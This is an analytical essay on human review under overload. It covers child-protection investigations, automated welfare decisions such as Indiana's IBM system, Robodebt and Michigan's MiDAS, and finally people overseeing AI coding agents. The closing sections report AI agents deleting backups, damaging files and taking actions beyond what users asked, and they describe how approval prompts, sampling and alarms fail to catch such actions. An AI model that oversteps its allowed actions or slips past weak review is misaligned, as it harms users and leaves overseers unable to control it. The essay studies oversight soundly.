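In January 2006, seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown was killed by her stepfather in New York City. The city's Administration for Children's Services had already received two reports about her family, for alleged physical abuse and for educational neglect. According to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Investigating Reports of Child Abuse & Neglect* (2016), the agency dismissed or otherwise disciplined 14 staff after her death. The city's Department of Investigation examined her case and those of other children who had died, and in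 2007 it reported serious inadequacies in the agency's investigations. The average caseload in 2006 was nearly 17, but that average includes the surge her death set off, so it is a poor measure of how busy the caseworkers were when they handled the reports about Nixzmary.

The city opened 57,145 investigations in fiscal 2006, 22% more than the year before. Its fiscal year runs from July to June, so she died about halfway through. If the first six months kept to the previous year's pace, the next six ran more than 40% above it. The total reached 59,615 in 2007, and even the lowest later year, 2013, was 15% above 2005. Newspaper coverage was only part of the cause. The city had also changed how schools report suspected abuse and had campaigned to get doctors and childcare staff to report more.

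Many caseworkers resigned, especially the less experienced ones. The city increased the number of investigative caseworkers from 898 in June 2005 to 1,346 two years later, but by 2008 the average caseworker had been in the job for only 2.4 years. The surge also delayed hiring for the unit that monitors families under court supervision by a year and a half. The agency had planned to spend the new money on that unit first, but moved the money to investigations instead.

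Caseworkers confirmed 33% of investigations in 2005 and an average of 39% from 2006 to 2016. If the extra reports had mostly been trivial, the share should have fallen. The agency's commissioner credited stronger investigations, and the Department of Investigation did find progress. But nervous or inexperienced caseworkers would also confirm more reports. Several studies in the review by Gibbs and colleagues describe social workers becoming more defensive, or intervening sooner, after a child's death made the news. In New York, fear of missing a case seems to have outweighed the pressure of the extra reports, which the Canadian evidence suggests should have lowered the share.

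England had a similar surge after 17-month-old Peter Connelly ("Baby P") died in London in August 2007. It began in November 2008, when the trial ended and newspapers could report the details. Councils' applications to take children into care rose from about 6,500 in 2008–09 to about 8,800 in 2009–10. The November start suggests that publicity drove the increase, rather than any change in the danger to children.

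A publicised death does not always lead to more investigations. In January 2014 a friend of his father's killed Myls Dobson, a four-year-old New Yorker whose family the monitoring unit had previously supervised. Another outcry and public campaign followed, but investigations fell slightly in the following fiscal year.

### Arizona's uninvestigated reports

In November 2013 Arizona officials disclosed that child protection staff had closed more than 6,000 reports of abuse or neglect since 2009 without investigating them. A small team had marked the reports "N.I.", for not investigated, although the law required an investigation. Caseworkers already had far more cases than the state's own standard allowed, and the closures kept thousands more from being assigned to them. Gregory McKay, a former police detective who ran a separate unit for criminal allegations, discovered the closures. Governor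 Jan Brewer ordered a review of the reports, and in January 2014 she replaced the agency with a new one.

In April 2010, the federal brief on caseloads cited Arizona's staffing, staff development and prevention work as examples of state strategies. By then, staff were already closing reports that no investigator had read. Arizona is the clearest case of the least-work outcome, since a caseworker who never receives a report spends no time on it. It also shows how an average caseload can mislead, because each report the team closed made the average lower than it would have been if staff had followed the law.

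### New York's lower caseloads and its workload study

In June 2016, New York's investigative caseworkers had an average of 10.6 cases each, below the agency's target of 12. That September, six-year-old Zymere Perkins died. The agency had reportedly investigated his family. Earlier that year, two city watchdogs had found that caseworkers did not consistently follow the guidelines for investigations and that supervision was often inadequate. Both published their reports before he died, so his death could not have influenced their findings.

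Some caseworkers were also under more strain than the average suggested. More than 170 of the 1,216 had 15 cases or more, and nearly a quarter had been in the job for less than a year in 2015. Another flaw, unrelated to caseloads or staffing levels, was that caseworkers sometimes checked their own work. If someone reported a family that was already under court supervision, the caseworker monitoring the family also investigated the new report. The agency agreed to assign those investigations to someone else.

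By November 2017 the average was 13.2. New York City Administration for Children's Services' *Workload Study* reports that it had fallen to 7.3 by November 2019, after the agency had spent heavily on reducing caseloads. The agency says that lower caseloads allow more thorough investigations, which is plausible. But the average depends on three things:

average caseload = (new cases per day × days each case stays open) ÷ number of caseworkers

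An average caseload can fall because there are more staff, fewer reports or faster closures. If cases stayed open for 60 days in 2017, the same staff with the same intake could reach an average of 7.3 by closing them after 33 days. Nothing suggests that New York did this, but the average alone is not enough to rule it out.

In a study that the city council required by law, Chapin Hall examined whether the time caseworkers spend on a case affects what happens to children. The researchers asked more than 2,400 staff how long each task takes on a standard case, and 57% answered. They averaged the answers for each office and compared the averages with the records of 164,539 children whose first investigation by the city was between 2015 and 2017. The outcomes were placement in foster care, referral to services and a further report within a year.

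Offices that reported spending more time on closing cases had fewer placements and fewer repeat reports. These differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the children's ages, the allegations and other case features, and the agency's summary gives this as the conclusion. Chapin Hall's text is inconsistent, because a later chapter says that time did affect service referrals and repeat reports.

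Neither version settles whether hurried investigations are less safe. Staff estimated their time, and the researchers did not observe how long anyone spent on a particular child. An office's average can look normal when half its caseworkers rush and the other half are thorough. The city passed the law that led to the study in 2018, so staff described their work after the investigations whose results those descriptions were supposed to explain. Above all, the study did not compare the same offices before and after caseloads fell. Chapin Hall warned against drawing causal conclusions from the results.

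The study found that managers and supervisors, who provide the second-line check, spent a substantial part of their time on administration, which may help explain the weak supervision that the watchdogs had found. After the first investigation, 66% of the children had no further contact with the agency by the end of 2018. Chapin Hall therefore suggested a shorter investigation for cases that staff could reliably identify as low risk. Such cases are hard to identify, because about one in five of the children with no further contact had a confirmed report, and a child with no further contact may be safe or may have gone unnoticed.

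### What a child's death can and cannot teach

Inquiries into deaths can establish what happened in one case in more detail than statistics can, but they are much less reliable as evidence about workload.

Child deaths are too rare to be a good measure of the quality of checks. Suppose an agency investigates 50,000 children a year and ten of them die from abuse. If a staffing cut raises the risk by 30%, the expected number rises to 13. But an agency with no change in risk would also record 13 or more deaths in about one year out of five, by chance. Death rates can also stay level while an agency's work changes greatly. According to *Responding to safety concerns and chronic needs*, a study of Ontario, investigations rose from about 20 to 53 per 1,000 children between 1993 and 2013, while the child homicide rate stayed fairly constant.

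Hindsight distorts the review of each case. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how an event turned out think the outcome was more predictable than other people do. In March 2023 a school in Surrey, England, reported bruises on ten-year-old Sara Sharif, and the council closed the case within a week. Her father and stepmother murdered her that August. Readers of the official review, published in November 2025, know about the murder from the first page, so the bruises look like a decisive clue. The sequence of events alone is not enough to tell whether the staff who closed the case were overloaded, careless or reasonably reassured.

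Warning signs are clearer after a death than before it. Suppose that in the imaginary agency with ten deaths, eight of the dead children had an earlier report on file, as did a fifth of all the other children. An inquiry would find the sign in eight of the ten files and ask why nobody acted. But the caseworkers had seen the same sign in about 10,000 files, and in all but eight of those the child survived.

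Inquiries into deaths also lack a comparison with offices where nothing went wrong. In the three-state survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 72.4% of all caseworkers exceeded the recommended caseload limit, so inquiries would find overloaded caseworkers in about the same share of fatal cases even if caseload made no difference.

An agency can avoid most of these problems by having reviewers examine a random sample of closed cases without knowing what later happened to the child. The sample would include ordinary cases from both busy and quiet offices, and it need not be large to reveal a serious lapse. If 3% of an agency's closed reports had never been investigated, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

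## Benefit systems in which automation replaced caseworkers

Human review can be overloaded, meaning a person examines each case without enough time, or absent, meaning nobody examines it. New York's busiest child protection workers had to hurry but still visited the families on their lists, while in Arizona nobody investigated the reports that staff had marked "N.I." Governments have sometimes removed human review on purpose by automating a check, partly to save on staff.

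One way to find the cause of an automated system's wrong decision is to ask whether an experienced caseworker, reviewing it with unlimited time and the same rules, would reach the same answer. If she would, the rules are at fault and more staff would not help. Otherwise, the agency's review was either absent or overloaded.

### Indiana's call centres

In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels said that Indiana's welfare system was "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars" and poor service. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes the state's reasons for replacing it. Officials expected that handling claims online and by phone would cost less and make it easier to apply. They also thought personal relationships between caseworkers and clients invited fraud. In one scandal a caseworker had colluded with members of a church congregation to take $62,000.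 The error rates were a weaker argument, since Indiana's SNAP error rate in fiscal 2007 was only slightly above the national average and below the rates in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, while the state kept the final decision on eligibility. Until then, each caseworker had taken her own list of families through the application in person. Under the new system, a computer put tasks into a queue and callers reached a different operator each time. Clients also had to resend documents that the state held only on paper.

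Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document was enough for a refusal, and the notice did not explain what was wrong. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman lost her Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had phoned to explain. Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended refusals early to make their work look more timely. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this when managers can see how quickly staff work but not how carefully.

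The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. The state then stopped the expansion because of these problems, leaving 33 of its 92 counties on the old system, and ended the contract in December 2009. Wu and Meyer used this partial rollout as a natural experiment. For example, if enrolment rises by 10% in the counties without the system and falls by 6% in those with it, the estimated effect is a loss of about 15%. They excluded the two most populous counties, which were unlike the rest, and used records of nearly 3 million recipients.

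| Programme | How often recipients must renew | Enrolment after one year | Added share of recipients leaving each month (percentage points) | Enrolment six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash aid for poor families with children) | Every 6 months | −24% | 1.05 | No difference |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | −15% | 0.74 | −3% (could be chance) |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | −4% | 0.04 (could be chance) | −2% |

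The comparison is convincing. SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups of counties for 18 years before the change. Afterwards, enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, hardly differed between the groups. Adding counties just across the state border to the comparison gave similar results.

Programmes that required more frequent renewals lost more recipients, because the agency could lose a document or miss a call at each renewal. Among people enrolled in all three programmes when the rollout began, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, SNAP enrolment by 4.2% and Medicaid enrolment hardly at all. Since these were the same people, differences in recipients' ability to cope don't explain the gap.

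Medicaid enrolment fell the least at first, but the loss lasted the longest. Four years after the contract ended, enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower. TANF recovered, probably because time limits kept moving people off the rolls and new recipients took their place, so most recipients six years later had never dealt with IBM.

### Who lost benefits at entry and at renewal

Wu and Meyer linked the welfare records to tax data to find out who had dropped out. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties had earlier incomes 8.9% lower than predicted from the comparison counties and were more often disabled, so the applicants who no longer got in were the better-off ones. People leaving SNAP also had incomes 7.9% lower and were more often disabled, so renewal was removing people who needed the help more.

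The proposed explanation is that a burdensome procedure drives away both people with little to gain and people who cannot manage it. The first group is more common among new applicants, and the second among long-term recipients. The average person who remained on SNAP was slightly poorer than the average recipient before the reform, so an official looking only at that average would have concluded that the reform had directed aid to the right people.

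Indiana's SNAP overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the country's, so the state could claim some success against wrongful approvals. Some of the people turned away were probably ineligible. But the comparison covers the whole state rather than just the automated counties, and it relies on quality samples from years when consultants were helping several states explain away errors. Wu and Meyer did not re-examine individual refusals, so they could not count the wrongful ones. There were probably many, because the people who lost benefits at renewal were poorer.

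People still handled the cases in Indiana, but they were overloaded. Workers with more time would have found many of the missing documents in the agency's own backlog. The rules made the overload more harmful by treating a missing document as a refusal to cooperate, the outcome the least-work hypothesis predicts for claims that people must document in full. The recession added to the strain but was not the main cause. The 12 counties in the first wave joined before the recession had pushed up applications, and they had the largest losses, although they also spent the longest under the system.

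### Robodebt and averaged incomes

Australia automated the recovery of past overpayments. Benefit recipients had to declare their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services compared these declarations with employers' reports to the tax office. Until 2015, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details.

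The government then decided to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. Catherine Holmes, who led a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with legal powers) into the scheme, described what changed in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A letter now told recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and created a debt. The savings depended on reducing officers' involvement. Staff designing the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number.

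Averaging annual income across fortnights can produce a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight on benefits. She owes nothing, yet she receives a bill for A$2,600, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

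From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected about 12,000 unanswered letters each week. Many letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had been through the online system.

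The department defended averaging as a last resort, used only when people had not taken the chance to correct the figures. But people had no reason to keep payslips for five years, and the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. The law also based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average was not evidence of those earnings, even if the person had not responded.

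### Warnings that changed nothing

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had said in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper for ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet weeks later said that no legal change was needed and did not mention averaging.

Several second-line checks failed to stop the scheme once it was running. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system produced accurate debts from the available information. Officials had at first withheld the 2014 advice from him, then explained it away, and they had considerable input into his report. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those people's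 cases but neither appealed nor stopped averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few outsiders knew about them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish one. It agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the Commission put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million. The staff savings also shrank, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to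 answer enquiries.

Robodebt applied a bad rule without review, and putting a person back at the end of the process would not have fixed it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when a recipient did not reply. Anyone following that procedure would have produced the same false debts. Earlier officers had prevented false debts by gathering evidence that the computer did not have.

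The tribunal was reviewing cases and was not overloaded, but the department did not apply the tribunal's findings to other cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and publishing the decisions in those cases. It also recommended better channels for front-line staff to report problems, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

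### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan used a similar rule to accuse people of fraud. The state had come out of the 2008 recession with its unemployment fund deep in debt to the federal government, after unemployment peaked at 15.3% (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Its auditor had found that the unemployment agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) lists its aims as paying only people who were entitled to benefits, handling claims faster, and saving money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff.

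*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS reached a fraud finding. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It recorded anyone who did not answer within 10 or 14 days as having committed fraud, although the form did not warn of this. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The law required intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages. In Patti Jo Cahoo's case, an alleged overpayment of $7,095 brought a penalty of $28,380.

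The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, and in little more than a year the agency's fraud income grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million. Many claimants appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state auditor found judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. In August 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone.

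The error rates for the whole period come from the agency's own review, not the state audit. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The 93% that Carr and others quote comes from an earlier, partial review, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat.

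### What the staff added

The 41-point gap suggests that human involvement helped, but it does not measure how much, because the agency did not choose at random which cases went to investigators. The comparison overstates the benefit if investigators mainly received the cases with the best evidence, and understates it if they mainly received the doubtful ones.

Some decisions that the agency attributed to examiners may also have been automated. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. But the system's log marked the decisions as automatic and showed several stages passing within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

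The reversal rate in cases with staff involvement helps to separate the causes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these cases and reversed 47.5%.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Cases per 100 re-examined |
|---|---|---|
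| Agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | 34 |
| Reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 7 |
| Information arrived after the decision and nobody had considered it | 7.5% | 4 |
| Claimant had not been overpaid at all | 5% | 2 |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% | Under 1 |

Most of the errors therefore came from a bad rule, the same kind of averaging that Australia used. Staff applied this rule too, working from the same decision trees as the computer, so they would have repeated the mistake even with more time. Careful review could more plausibly have prevented the other 13 or so wrong findings per 100, where someone needed to phone the claimant, read a late letter or check that there was an overpayment. Thirteen is probably a low estimate, because some of the averaging cases may also have contained other mistakes.

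The shortage of staff time is much less well documented than the bad rule. A consultant wrote in a September 2014 report, quoted by Government Technology, that tasks from old cases made up 33% of the agency's workload, and expected the backlog to continue. The appeals queue peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. These figures are consistent with a surge that the computer had helped to cause, but no one has published how long examiners spent on each case.

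The consulting firm CSG, which advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency did not do this for its automated fraud findings. The proposal would have been safer than having no examiner, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer and none to agree with it. Under the least-work hypothesis, busy examiners would have agreed too often. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and it recommended spreading income when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information.

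### When people do not appeal

Michigan's defenders could point to the right of appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune from suit by the four remaining plaintiffs. The court noted that all four had received notices and had a chance at a hearing before the state took any money.

That ruling decided whether the supervisors had broken clearly established law, not whether appeals caught the errors. Appeals mostly did not catch them. People appealed only 4,955 of the fraud findings from those two years and left 62,784 unappealed, so about 93% never reached this second check. Some people had moved, and others had stopped reading the agency's emails because they no longer claimed benefits. When an agency accuses people long after their benefits have ended, it cannot assume that those who don't respond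 accept the decision.

Some people who did not appeal lost their homes or went bankrupt. Michigan later refunded more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. State law now forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Automation that leaves the decision to staff

Requiring a person's involvement does not guarantee much scrutiny. Charette describes a computerised system that rated disabilities for the US veterans' department and awarded significantly more than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings, which suggests automation bias.

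It is harder to find sound evidence that automation can relieve caseworkers without making decisions less accurate. Wu and Meyer cite earlier research on the benefits of automatic enrolment and simpler sign-up technology. Such studies mainly measure enrolment, which can rise without decisions becoming more accurate.

Australia's practice before 2015 is the most promising example here. The computer compared millions of records, which officers could not have done by hand, and officers investigated the 20,000 most suspicious files. Holmes thought these reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money in the years concerned. If so, the department was using computers for the kind of triage that can protect quality when staff are short, and Robodebt was largely an attempt to recover the remainder. But her judgment concerns the value of the overpayments officers found and does not establish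 how often they were right.

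## Studies of people who check AI agents

People who oversee AI agents can approve each action, review finished work, check a sample, or look only at what a computer has flagged, as Australia's compliance officers did before Robodebt. The best records of how they cope come from software development, where coding agents edit files and run commands and most approvals are logged. In the British asylum system, by comparison, the inspectors counted the caseworkers who used AI tools but not how often a caseworker accepted a wrong summary.

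### Four ways to oversee an agent

An agent that needs approval for each action waits for a person to agree before it deletes a file or sends a message. The reviewer's load grows with the number of actions, and she has to be available whenever the agent asks. Some products ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan-level approval, in which the user approves a whole plan once. The coding agent Devin, for example, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code.

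Finished work can wait in a queue until a reviewer has time, and the reviewer's workload grows with the agents' output. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it delivers. A reviewer could read every line of a good program without learning that the agent had deleted a backup while writing it.

Sampling lets a manager set reviewers' workload in advance, as the Home Office did when it cut its asylum sample to 2%. Alarm software monitors the agent and alerts a person only when something looks wrong, so reviewers handle few cases but don't see problems the alarm misses.

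As a made-up example, take a company whose ten agents each perform 200 actions and deliver one finished change a day.

| Form of oversight | Reviewer's work in a day | Hours | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 2,000 requests at 15 seconds | 8.3 | Harm from steps that each look harmless |
| Reviewing finished work | 10 changes at 30 minutes | 5.0 | Damage done along the way |
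| Sampling 2% of actions | 40 actions at 5 minutes | 3.3 | Nearly every individual error |
| Answering alarms on 1% of actions | 20 alarms at 5 minutes | 1.7 | Whatever the alarm misses |

If the company doubles its agents, every load doubles unless it samples a smaller share or makes the alarm less sensitive, and either change lets more errors through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each action as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it becomes rubber-stamping when volume is high. Oversight from a distance can handle high volume but detects harm to individuals late.

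### How often users say yes

The AI company Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026). New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

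The rise in automatic approval does not necessarily reflect growing trust. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that some users may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences.

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an independent study of software practitioners, cites an approval rate of 93% from earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% in August, though the two figures may not cover the same users. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

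Practitioners give mixed accounts of how carefully they check AI agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Like inquiries into child deaths, the study covers only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often the same habits did no harm.

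### Careful people also approve 97%

A reviewer who never looks will approve everything, but so will a careful one if every request is harmless. The approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − (share of requests that are bad × share of those caught) − (share that are harmless × share of those refused)

Suppose one request in 100 is bad. A careful user who catches 90% of the bad requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones, perhaps because she prefers another method, approves 97.1% of all requests. A careless user who catches only 10% of the bad requests and refuses 3% of the harmless ones approves 96.9%. The approval rate barely distinguishes them, just as a tribunal's reversal rate cannot show whether first decisions were good or review was weak.

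According to Anthropic's figures, the same users behave quite differently when the question is worth their time, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. Users have opinions about the choices in a plan, so they often reject one because they want the work done another way, which is not evidence that they would notice danger. The rejections do suggest that users don't agree to everything by reflex.

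Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing which requests are bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Several research teams did this in 2026.

### Planted errors

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested the commands on the automated check in its "auto mode", which replaces most prompts, and the check blocked 937 of them (89%).

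The testers had little reason to care because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and its comparison omits the number of harmless commands that the automated check blocked. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline during sessions, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Repetition seems a more likely cause.

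People without programming experience did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

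Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions, the AI model about 54% and the group with rules about 40%. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person but gave worse protection. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

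Fewer prompts did not make people more careful, which counts against the simplest account of approval fatigue. Yan warns that the experiment can't isolate the reason because the three designs differ in several ways. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can hardly control. User-written rules could offer an alternative, but most people in the experiment did not use them to decide anything.

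The gap between 60% and 13.6% is probably largely due to how common the errors were. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were out of bounds, so participants soon learned that they would often have to refuse. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, which is closer to real use. The tasks also differed, since Yan described actions in everyday terms and the testers had to interpret commands.

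### Defects that pass the automatic tests

Reviewing finished work leaves more time to think, but the errors can be subtler. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read, edit and test the code as much as they liked.

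Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Similarly, the patent examiners' grants held up less well when the examiners had fewer hours. Here, though, some of the extra time was a result of finding the defect, because repairing it takes time.

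Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants did no better after seeing a failure than before (40% and 39%), so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a visible mistake makes people more alert only for the next task. The effect of feedback may last longer. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their earlier solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could also explain part of that.

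*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they used the usual list of steps and summaries. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

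### Automation bias and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A person may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's advice despite better evidence against it. Researchers can detect the second error by asking people for their judgment before and after showing them the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, sometimes under time pressure. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, the experts followed the AI in moving their estimate across a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, or about 7% of all assessments. This figure understates how often experts follow wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. Under time pressure the rate was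 still about 7%, but the resulting errors seemed larger. These are descriptive figures from a reduced sample, so they are suggestive at most.

Effort probably matters more than time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, as the least-work hypothesis predicts, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

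*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that did not find it tested experts doing work like their own, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's 13.6%. Professionals who are responsible for the result would probably catch more, though nobody has run that planted-command test on people working in their own code.

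There is also weaker evidence from real sessions. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect which users chose each mode.

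The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. But Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that passing the checks proved little, and most silent defects still got through.

### Code review at three times the volume

Programmers usually submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague reads before the changes are merged into the shared code. AI agents can now write pull requests far faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run record, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per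 engineer within a year.

The company reached the target in ten months. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
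| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes the company merged before, it later merged 310, and the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People seem to have kept doing the careful reviews they had time for and approved the rest with little checking. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones, even after adjusting for size.

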